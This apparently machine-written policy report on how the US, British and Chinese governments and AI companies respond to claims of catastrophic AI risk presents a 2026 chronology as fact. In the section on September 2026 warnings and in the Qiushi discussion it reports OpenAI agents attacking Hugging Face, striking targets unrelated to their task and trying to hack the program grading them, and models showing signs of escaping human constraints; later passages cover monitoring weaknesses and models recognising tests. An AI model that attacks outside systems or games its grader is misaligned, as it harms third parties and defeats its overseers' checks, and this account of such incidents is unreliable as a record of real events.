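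On 8 November ABC News reported that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Its sources were two former government officials, who wanted to stay anonymous to protect people still working there. Critics feared that the president's staff could alter or mute findings about cybersecurity and biological weapons to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the unit more influence and perhaps more money.

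A tiny unit in a large department is easy to ignore, and a president is more likely to act on a warning that reaches him. But testers who report to the people who set AI policy have a reason to give them findings that fit the policy, and under an informal arrangement they have no written rule to invoke if someone asks them to change a finding. The American intelligence agencies at least had a procedure for recording dissent before the Iraq war.

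Trump has also asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks. The White House mentioned the request while describing his new Super Intelligence Force, whose formation CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) covered in October. Trump had just called the danger a hoax and did not have to commission a study of it, so the decision counts in his favour. The conditions for the study are poor, though, because Kratsios, the science adviser who co-chairs the council, also helps to run the testing unit and was chosen by Trump to draft the new definition.

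Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is serious, treats the council's report as one expert's statement, and thinks there is an even chance that the council will repeat the president's view whatever it believes. By the earlier arithmetic, if the council concludes that the danger is small, the reader's estimate should fall to 40%, whereas the same conclusion from an honest expert would have lowered it to 20%. If the council concludes that the danger is serious, the estimate should rise to 80%. The council could make a reassuring report much more convincing by publishing its evidence and letting members who disagree say so in print.

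### Did warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Critics of Biden-era AI policy make the opposite complaint, that government concern about catastrophe drew money and attention away from the harm AI already does. If so, official endorsement would have distorted research, as suppression can.

Biden's own documents give the charge little support. His 2023 order had whole sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, and his safety institute invited partners to study discrimination in its old research agreement. The institute's funding was also too small to displace much other research. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, while the National Science Foundation was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on AI research of every kind.

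Even if money was not scarce, warnings about AI catastrophe could draw attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 members of the public, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe but stayed just as worried about present harms, which concerned them more in any case. The experiments did not test ministers or funders, who have to choose between proposals.

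Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) work at the AI Now Institute, which criticizes the power of technology companies. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that AI companies and safety organizations have skipped a step that engineers take when building reactors and aircraft, which is to ask how much risk society will accept and then prove that a design stays below it. They say that by invoking an arms race and speculative "existential" risks, these groups have set their own standards and taken over terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults) without the demanding methods behind them. They think this leads armed forces to adopt unreliable AI too quickly.

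Khlaaf and Myers West mainly criticize the industry, and they offer an argument but no count of lost research. The argument is persuasive on who should decide how much risk is acceptable, but less so on catastrophic risk itself, because the older standards are strict. Chauncey Starr, the nuclear engineer whose work they treat as a model, proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. If AI had a 5% chance of killing everyone within ten years, each person's risk would be about 1 in 200 per year, or 50 times Starr's limit. Khlaaf and Myers West could fairly reply that nobody can measure the 5% the way engineers measure how often a valve fails. Even so, a government that took such an estimate seriously and applied Starr's rule would be far more cautious than any government has been.

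The best evidence for crowding out comes from Britain in 2025, after the period that critics usually complain about. When the British government renamed its institute that February, it said the institute would focus on the most serious risks and would not work on bias or free speech. A month later, the American agency NIST dropped both fairness and safety from its new agreement. Research on present harms therefore lost official support when governments turned to security, though the American government was also retreating from the safety agenda at the time. Nobody has yet compared the change in the number of papers on biased or unreliable AI after 2023 with the change in a comparison field, as Furman and colleagues did for stem cells, so a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed.

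### Britain dropped "safety" and kept publishing

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the same time as the American one. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after Vance's speech in Paris, so observers could reasonably suspect that ministers were following Washington. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change, and gave it a new team on criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and child abuse images.

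He was mostly right about the work on catastrophic risk. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Loss of control is the catastrophic risk that a "security" institute might have been expected to drop. The institute has also kept publishing, including a December 2026 report on how AI systems are becoming harder to monitor.

The American and British governments both took "safety" out of their institute's name in the first half of 2025, and both institutes kept publishing, the American one with its DeepSeek evaluations. The American reports stopped only when officials ordered it in June 2026, while the British reports continued. The British institute has no stronger legal protection, though. It belongs to a government department, and a minister could silence it in the same way.

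Britain also spends much more. ABC News puts CAISSI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for Britain. That is about $1.20 per British resident and 3 cents per American. Congress set the $10 million limit when Biden was president and official concern was at its height, so Trump's views do not explain the gap. Biden's government endorsed the need for testing without paying for much of it. OpenAI has since urged policymakers to give the unit more money and support, which counts against the view that the industry simply wants weak testers.

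### Effects on research and dissent so far

The clearest documented effect is that the American unit stopped telling the public about the technology it tests, even as its access grew. In 2024 it had testing agreements with two companies. By June 2026, according to CSIS, it had them with most of the leading developers, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Outsiders can still learn a good deal from the British institute, which also tests American models.

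The unit has also lost people. Its first director left in February 2025. The administration hired another in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also the unit's acting director, and ABC News reported other departures. Waldinger's work on German universities suggests that losing good scientists does lasting damage, although the losses he studied were far larger.

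Several other feared harms are undocumented. In February 2025 NIST was reportedly preparing to lay off 497 people, and commentators predicted the end of the safety institute, but it survived under two new names. Critics worry that the White House will rewrite CAISSI's findings, but no report of an altered finding has appeared. LeCun warned that American scientists would move abroad, and nobody has measured how many AI researchers did so because of these policies. Nobody has surveyed self-censorship among people who study AI risk either. The sex researchers in Kempner's study changed their wording after hostile attention alone, so some AI researchers have probably done the same, but the share could be 5% or 50%.

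Open dissent has survived quite well. Budd challenged the White House in writing, members of Congress followed in August, and company leaders kept warning of disaster after the president called them conspirators. All of these people have some protection, such as an elected seat or a large company. Federal scientists have much less. One sign of this is that the former officials who described CAISSI's new arrangement would speak only anonymously. The government is not known to have dismissed a federal scientist for a finding about AI risk, but because the reports are secret, outsiders would have difficulty spotting such a case.

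The administration could remove much of that doubt without revealing anything useful to an attacker. CAISI could publish a list of every model it tests, with the date, the kind of danger it tested for and whether a report exists. Congress could then ask for a particular report, and readers could see whether the government was releasing only the results it liked.

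## China's official warnings about AI and the limits on debating them

Chinese officials who warn that AI could escape human control answer to the Communist Party, which also decides what people may publish about AI. When a Chinese scientist repeats the warning, outsiders have few ways to tell whether the scientist believes it or repeats it only because doing so is safe. Chinese authorities spoke about AI's dangers at least four times in the second half of 2026, and they disagreed about which danger to fear most.

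### Four statements of unequal rank

China's president and Party leader, Xi Jinping, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 with the speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance*. According to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, his fullest earlier remarks on AI came in closed Politburo study sessions, and outsiders saw only summaries.

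Xi asked for close attention to AI's 内生 risks, which arise within the technology, and its 衍生 risks, from its use. He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep AI under human control (处于人类控制之下). He did not say in that passage how likely people are to lose control. He also praised open-source AI. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a discussion among analysts of Chinese technology, Jordan Schneider and Aqib Zakaria concluded that Beijing sees AI as a normal technology that a country should spread widely and protect with good cybersecurity, much like the internet.

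Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on 13 September in the internet regulator's magazine. According to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), he did not mention human extinction. His greatest worry was that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" would damage social stability, and his second was that AI would make personal data easier to steal. Le Grand Continent's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), which introduces a French translation, argues that the Party mainly fears losing political control. Chen ranks far below Xi, but his ministry can detain people, so his list of dangers may influence researchers more than a conference speech does.

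That same week, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times, China rebuffed what it saw as American "fearmongering". Officials nevertheless let Chinese media report the American warnings. The Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Party's main newspaper, reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig (2026) translated the article in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. On the same day, the news site Guancha (观察者网) published *OpenAI's chief scientist sounds the alarm* (2026), which retold at length an essay in which the scientist admitted that no laboratory knows how to monitor and align advanced AI.

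The most alarming statement appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, under the byline Qing Yuan (青原), with no post or institution given. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), Qing Yuan writes that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints (脱离人类约束的迹象), and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival (威胁人类生存).

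This warning is one sentence in a paragraph that also covers faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Most of the essay is about the gap between rich and poor countries and the weakness of international rules. Qing Yuan recommends red lines and human control, but also room for industry to experiment, and does not propose slowing AI down. The essay suggests that countries start by cooperating on easy subjects such as disaster relief and climate warnings.

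### Translating the warning

Several Chinese terms have no single English equivalent, and the choice of translation can make an official sound more or less worried.

| Term | Usual translations | What the choice affects |
|---|---|---|
| 安全 (*anquan*) | safety; security | Whether the speaker means accidents, attacks or banned content |
| 失控 (*shikong*) | loss of control | Whether one program has misbehaved or AI has escaped people altogether |
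| 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*) | intelligence explosion; intelligence burst | Whether AI is improving itself or just progressing fast |
| 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) | artificial general intelligence (AGI); general-purpose AI | Whether the state is aiming at human-level AI |

The dispute over *Qiushi* concerns the phrase 智能爆发. The word 爆发 is used for volcanoes, epidemics and booming markets, while 爆炸 is used for bombs. Yu Huashen's column *Existential Risk and Frontier AI Research* (2026) uses 智能爆炸 for the technical idea, in which automated researchers compress ten years of progress into one year or less. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that some Chinese readers take the journal's phrase as the looser "intelligence burst". On that reading, Qing Yuan might only be describing a period of rapid progress.

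The context favours the stronger reading. Earlier in the essay, Qing Yuan writes that advanced AI agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution (持续自我进化), which is close to what English-speaking researchers mean by an intelligence explosion. The dispute is also less important because nobody has proposed a milder translation of "threaten human survival".

### Policy change or a journal's opinion

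A statement becomes official in the Party system when people lower down have to repeat it and act on it. Typically the leader uses a phrase, and ministers and Party journals cite it. The State Council, China's cabinet, then writes it into plans, which regulators turn into enforceable rules. Wording can also start lower down and reach the leader later. Chen and Gu (2026), in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, note that the State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The guidelines came out in August 2025, almost a year before Xi used nearly the same words in Shanghai.

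"Human control" of AI has passed through every stage of becoming an official position. Xi has endorsed it, and a follow-up article on *Qiushi*'s website calls his remarks a fundamental guide (根本遵循). National rules on AI agents require them to be safe and controllable. The claim that AI might threaten human survival has so far gone no further than a Party journal. It has no visible backing in funding, jobs or law, so it is not yet an official position.

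jacquesthibs gives both sides of the argument over what the essay means. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. Others may see the journal's own view and no change of policy. *Qiushi* belongs to the Central Committee, so its editors would hardly print such a sentence by accident, and the journal's website repeated it word for word on 27 November. On the other hand, the proposals in the essay are ones the government already supported, and a minister had listed the main dangers two months earlier without mentioning human survival.

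Chen's silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because a state security minister would naturally write about spies and unrest. The essay also came out three days before Xi met Trump at the November summit, when Chinese officials had reason to show that they took AI risk seriously. It supports a case that Beijing has made for years. Qing Yuan argues that no country can manage the dangers alone, then criticizes "certain countries", clearly meaning the United States, for export controls and exclusive clubs.

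*Qiushi*'s website had already used the risk in this way. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Zhong Yan's commentary there, *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026), cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely. Zhong Yan blamed America's reliance on the market and presented the attack as proof. Soviet officials similarly used nuclear winter to argue against American weapons while building more of their own.

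Most likely, the Party now lets its writers say that AI might threaten human survival but doesn't require anyone to act on it. If the phrase appears in a speech by Xi or in a State Council plan, the case that policy has changed will be much stronger.

### What official concern has changed

The *Qiushi* essay was less than three weeks old in early December, so it cannot yet have affected budgets or institutes. Official concern about losing control of AI is older. In September 2024, a national standards committee published an AI safety framework whose list of possible future risks included an AI acquiring resources by itself and trying to take control from humans. Zeng Yi, who argues that AI could cause human extinction, was running a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance by January 2026. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing promoted, opened in Shanghai the same year,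 though its work covers development as much as safety.

It is less clear whether the government checks models for dangerous abilities before they are released. In ChinaTalk's discussion, Zakaria doubted that regulators test models for skill at hacking or biology. His colleague Irene Zhang agreed that the written rules do not require it, but suspected that the internet regulator stays in close touch with the companies and has a good idea of what is coming. Chen and Gu, writing in the Global Times, celebrated the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters that anyone can download. Nobody can recall a model after people have copied it, so a government that feared losing control of AI most would probably have hesitated over such a release.

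If something does go wrong, the public may not find out. According to a ChatGPT outline reproduced in Cowhig's *Preventing AI Doomsday?* (2026), Chinese organizations must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours, but much of the risk information they submit is not published. A chatbot's outline is only a lead, but if it is accurate, Chinese regulators may be well informed about accidents that Chinese researchers outside the affected company never hear of.

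The state is also pushing hard for the technology it warns about. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research institute, finds targets linked to AGI in the AI Plus plan, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. In 2017 readers could safely take 通用人工智能 in government documents to mean general-purpose AI, but ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* points out that the 2026 Five-Year Plan lists it separately from general-purpose models. Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025) argues that policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong the leadership thinks China's technology and economy are. If this is right, a downturn could quickly weaken the official concern.

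The best sign that the concern is serious would be a rise in spending on loss-of-control research after the warnings, but this report has no figures for that spending. *An Analysis of Global AI Governance*, a 2025 article by Ge Huilin and colleagues, lists the risks in its summary as data security, biased algorithms and ethical failures. Three of its five authors work at the National Natural Science Foundation, a leading funder of Chinese research. This gives researchers some reason to doubt that proposals to study an AI takeover would be funded.

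Chinese company leaders have said little about catastrophe. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slowdown in September, Chinese technology bosses stayed discreet, according to Le Grand Continent. They talk much more freely about AI that improves itself. jacquesthibs reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". Lily Ottinger of ChinaTalk came away from visits to Chinese laboratories thinking that their researchers will make models exactly as safe as the law requires, because they are short of computing power.

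### What Chinese researchers can dispute

Chinese scholars were discussing extinction before *Qiushi* did. In *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Yao Xu and Zhang Ao wrote that AI might eventually lead to extinction. CCTV News featured Yao in its coverage of Xi's speech, *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026), so writing about extinction does not seem to have hurt his career. In January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, printed a dialogue with Zeng Yi, who said that the core danger of superintelligence was that it might not share human values and might escape control. In July, according to Guancha, Zeng told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the risk of AI causing extinction had always existed. An opinion piece in *China Daily*, *Superintelligence development* (2026), argued that it is better to slow down a bit.

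Scholars can also criticize such fears. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai's *Beyond the Nuclear Analogy Trap* (2025), paid for by a state social science fund, argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons hides real differences between them. Chen Yun (陈云), in *AI 时代的数智治理* (2025), wants to move past both technological utopia and stories of doomsday. A report from CGAIG, the Fudan University centre where Yao Xu is secretary-general, identifies unproven assumptions in current thinking about AI risk, such as the idea that AI develops in one line from narrow to general to superhuman systems.

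These writers criticize how other people reason about the danger, but none of them flatly denies it. Zhong Yan had to quote the French-born scientist Yann LeCun for a flat denial. LeCun thinks that people who expect an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. *Qiushi*'s website printed his view, so merely mentioning it is clearly acceptable. But the sceptical Chinese papers from 2025 predate the November essay, and if officials start treating the essay's warning as settled, future sceptics may have a harder time.

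Debate is much more restricted when the danger is the Chinese state. The threats in these official texts and scholarly papers come from criminals, foreign governments, careless companies and the machines themselves. Qing Yuan worries about autonomous weapons and commanders who have too little time to decide, but names no Chinese weapon. Barnett and Scher list a permanent authoritarian regime among the catastrophes AI could bring. A researcher in Beijing who applied that argument to the Party would risk prosecution as well as funding, because Chinese law makes inciting subversion of state power a crime. The 2023 rules for generative AI services also ban such content from model output.

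Official tolerance of a technical debate is weak evidence of political freedom. Chinese geneticists could argue with Lysenko's followers at Qingdao in 1956, but scientists of every kind faced persecution soon afterwards. When a government that censors debate endorses the claim that AI poses catastrophic risks, it can encourage research on AI turning against everyone while leaving almost unexamined the risk that rulers will use AI to make themselves impossible to remove.

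This report has no survey of self-censorship among Chinese AI researchers to compare with Kempner's 17% who dropped a study or with the Canadian figures. The closest evidence is Ottinger's anecdotal account of people in the industry wondering whether they will be next after Jack Ma, the Alibaba founder whose business empire the authorities reined in after he criticized financial regulators. Their worry is about business, and it does not show what anyone left out of a paper.

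Direct questions would probably fail even if someone could ask them. A better method is the *list experiment*, which political scientists already use to study support for the Party. One random group of AI researchers would see four harmless statements, and each person would report only how many they agree with. A second group would see the same four plus "The state's use of AI is a serious danger". If the averages were 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% of the second group would agree with the added statement, although nobody could tell which people they were. If only 5% admitted to that view when asked openly, about 35% would be hiding it. The method is imprecise, and with 500 people in each group, the 40% could easily be wrong by ten points.

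### Agreement with foreign researchers

Chinese and foreign scientists often appear to agree about AI safety, and on some specific claims they do. For example, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, including Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, warned of an irreversible loss of human control. Tsinghua then published the whole paper in Chinese.

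Agreement about "AI safety" in general means less, because 安全 covers both safety and security. Chinese could use the same word before and after Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name. The word also covers political control of content. Chen and Gu describe a test of how 38 models handled 313 high-risk questions about science and technology, which resembles Western tests for misuse. They then quote a Tsinghua dean, Zhu Xufeng, who says society is concerned about "content security and data security". In China, content security includes keeping banned political material out of a chatbot's answers. Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan (2025), in *China's Approach to Global AI Security Governance*, interpret AI 安全 more broadly still, through Xi's Global Security Initiative, a programme for relations between states.

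Suppose a survey asks 100 researchers in China and 100 in another country whether AI safety needs more funding, and 80 in each group say yes. If half of the 80 in China take "AI safety" to mean blocking banned content, only 40 share the foreign researchers' concern about accidents and loss of control, but the survey would show equal support. The survey could also understate concern, because a Chinese researcher who is tired of censorship might answer no despite being very worried that AI will escape control. A careful survey would avoid the term "AI safety" and ask about specific events, such as an AI system copying itself to computers its owners cannot reach.

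Pressure to agree makes apparent agreement harder to interpret, even when everyone means the same thing. If *Qiushi*'s warning becomes the official line and many Chinese experts repeat it whatever they believe, new Chinese warnings would be much weaker evidence, by the earlier calculation, while statements that the danger is small would be as strong as before. Warnings from before November 2026, such as Zeng's and Yao's, would deserve more trust than later ones, although both men had reason to know that Beijing already favoured talk of human control.

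Pressure can also come from abroad. Ottinger could not tell how much Chinese researchers discuss AI safety because they believe in it and how much because the global research community expects them to. A Chinese scientist who wants invitations to foreign conferences has a reason to express concern about AI, apart from any pressure from the Party.

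## How AI companies respond when a government takes a side

American AI companies are much freer than Chinese ones to contradict their government, but doing so can hurt their business. The government buys their products, can stop them from offering models to foreigners, and enforces antitrust law, which bars competitors from making deals that restrict what customers can buy. The companies also depend on investors and on a small pool of highly skilled workers. These pressures should affect companies differently depending on whether the government endorses or denies the catastrophic-risk claim.

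| Pressure on the company | If the government endorses the claim | If the government denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Advertise caution and limits on use | Play down danger and drop limits that officials dislike |
| Export permits | Offer models for testing | Avoid annoying the officials who grant permits |
| Antitrust law | Agree on common safety rules with official cover | Avoid joint talk of slowing down |
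| Investors | Show readiness for coming rules | Promise speed |
| Staff | Reassure recruits who expect caution | Speak out, or lose worried employees |

When a government denies the risk, four of the five pressures push AI companies toward silence, and only pressure from staff pushes them toward warnings. If the government instead accepts the risk, all five make it easy for a company to express concern, so its warnings are weaker evidence that its leaders mean them.

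A company may talk about danger without building more slowly. Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion a year if both develop AI carefully, and $8 billion if both race, because racing costs more. If only one races, it earns $13 billion and the careful one earns $4 billion. Each company earns more by racing whatever the other does, so both race, and each earns $2 billion less than if both had been careful. A president's announcement that the danger is real changes none of these figures. A $5 billion fine for racing would make being careful more profitable. A racer would then earn $8 billion against a careful rival, where a careful company would earn $10 billion, and $3 billion against another racer, where a careful company would earn $4 billion. An official position should therefore affect what companies say more than how fast they build, unless a rule comes with it.

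### The warnings of September 2026

Early in September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who helped train Anthropic's models, resigned and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by rushing to build a superintelligence that can improve itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that employees of both companies responded in public, some giving the high estimates of extinction risk quoted earlier. In *Pacing consensus*, Robin Sloan (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards.

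On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors and because a group of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Because this forecast concerns what such a group could do, the absence of a takeover in 2027 would not refute it.

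That weekend, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and Elon Musk also responded favourably. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. According to ABC News, Trump phoned Huang during a podcast interview on 14 September, the day of the "hoax" posts, and the two agreed that there was too much alarm about AI. Stocks slipped that morning because a slowdown could reduce demand for chips and data centres. Huang's opinion is therefore in line with his business interests, though that does not make it wrong.

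Trump had told reporters on 10 September that he had no concerns about extinction, so Amodei and Altman knew they were contradicting him. They did not retreat after his posts, even though Vice President Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). Four of the five pressures favoured silence, and their staff may help to explain why the two executives spoke out anyway. Semafor judged that most of Anthropic's earlier fights with the White House had improved its reputation among the engineers it wanted to recruit. The Hugging Face attack is an equally good explanation, because it gave executives something new to worry about.

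The companies' conduct fits the two-company example better than their words do. The only step Amodei committed Anthropic to taking on its own was letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Limits on speed were to come later, through coordination with competitors and then with other countries. On 29 September, OpenAI announced products meant to make its AI more independent. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, *The New York Times* reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before their models began hacking outside systems.

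Official dismissal may still have silenced others, since the people who spoke out run some of the world's most valuable companies and can afford lawyers. If a start-up removed a paragraph about AI risk from its website to protect a government contract, the change would probably go unnoticed.

### Three government actions against AI companies

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over the company's limits on military use of its model, Claude. The National (2026) reported that Anthropic refused to remove protections from its technology, and Semafor mentions its objection to autonomous weapons. In late February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. By June the Pentagon had moved at least two thirds of its AI work to other companies' models, according to Fortune (2026). It had other suppliers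 available. In May it had announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

The investors' guide *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that on 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation, rejecting the Pentagon's justification. But the dispute was about what a military may do with AI today. The Pentagon did not cite Anthropic's views on human extinction as a reason for the label, and the dispute over weapons is enough to explain it.

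In the second action, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to take both offline, according to The Executive Brief's *Commerce can shut Anthropic down*. They returned on 1 July. The White House acted because it was worried that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic had brushed this concern aside.

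The government again did not cite Anthropic's opinions as a reason. Some suspicion is natural, because the government was already fighting the company in court. But Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reported in October that OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. That suggests officials were worried about powerful models in general, although they only asked OpenAI and compelled Anthropic.

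The third action came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The investigation started before the September warnings, and here too the companies' views on catastrophe were not a stated reason. Their public statements could still become evidence, because a company that advertises its product as safe while its staff privately believe otherwise may be deceiving customers. The investigation therefore gives companies a reason to be careful about reassuring the public as well as alarming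 it.

Trump came closest to linking these powers to speech in his 14 September posts. He accused Amodei by name of pretending to be a "perfect little angel" and said that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory powers over these companies". Edelson (2026), in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*, also quotes him warning "Conspiracy Theorists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. The posts led to no known action against a company, but an executive could reasonably read them as a threat.

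In the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, Anthropic warned investors that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The company also listed the government's attitude to it as a possible cause of lost revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The warning is good evidence that Anthropic thinks it could be punished for its views. It is weak evidence that this has happened, because lawyers include almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, since shareholders can sue over an omission but seldom over too much caution.

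The same reasoning applies to a more striking line in Anthropic's S-1, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported the line alongside the usual warnings. Anthropic would have a legal incentive to include it even if the chance of such harm were tiny.

### The accord and the lawsuit

On 29 September, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump gathered the heads of the leading companies at the White House to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI all signed. The one-page accord covers internal controls, inside and outside audits, and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding". His adviser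 David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so auditors who start work in December will have no agreed standards to audit against. Hiring them early may still be useful if they help write the standards, but it will be harmful if companies choose auditors first and then settle on standards those auditors can easily certify.

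Biden, who had endorsed part of the catastrophic-risk claim, made safety reports compulsory, though the rule lasted less than 15 months. Trump denied the claim and obtained promises that no court can enforce. This difference is consistent with their opinions. Yet more companies have testing agreements with the government now than under Biden, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force. Basu presents the accord as Washington's answer to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Trump seems to have gone further in response to these incidents than his stated opinion would suggest.

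Companies can safely make a joint promise when the president invites them to, but discussing a slowdown on their own is riskier. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press. Under this theory, an agreement among chatbot makers to improve their products more slowly harms paying customers just as an agreement to raise prices would.

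American courts generally want evidence of an actual agreement, because companies may lawfully reach the same decision separately. Public essays and posts are weak evidence of a secret deal, but the plaintiffs could argue that Amodei's essay openly invited a deal. He had written that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support, and he had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman thought that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the question in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

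The suit, which officials did not bring, shows how a government can discourage a slowdown by doing nothing. A government that accepted the warnings could pass a law limiting the pace of AI development for all companies, and they could comply without an agreement among themselves. Until it does, companies risk a private lawsuit whenever they discuss slowing down together.

### Outside reviewers and silent official testers

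The government's own testers stopped publishing in June. On 9 September, a group of advocates asked Trump to publish at least the rules under which the government now reviews new models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Outside reviewers could supply some of the missing evidence. The best-known is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and studies their risks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the danger of AI agents going rogue inside companies.

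Anthropic publishes its own assessments too. In its *Risk Report* of August 2026, it argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own, but raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low". It also listed weaknesses in its argument, such as that models might recognize tests more often than it believes, and included a review of the assessment written by its own AI, Claude.

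Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's verdict on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. This disagreement matters because a model that is safe only through lack of ability will stop being safe as it improves.

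The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. METR states that the company removed nothing and that no conclusion changed, and the published criticisms make this easy to believe.

A company's power to block reviews need not make the favourable ones less informative. Suppose a reviewer judges correctly four times in five whether a model is dangerous, and the company blocks half of all alarming reviews. A published "low risk" review still has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 for danger, because the company has no reason to block it. The company blocks 40% of all reviews if the model is dangerous and 10% if it is not, so a missing review has a ratio of 4 and is as much evidence of danger as a published alarming one. Readers can use that evidence only if they know that someone was writing a review,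 so companies should announce each review when it begins. The calculation also assumes that reviewers do not soften their findings to get invited back, which is the same worry about reputation that Morris's adviser had.

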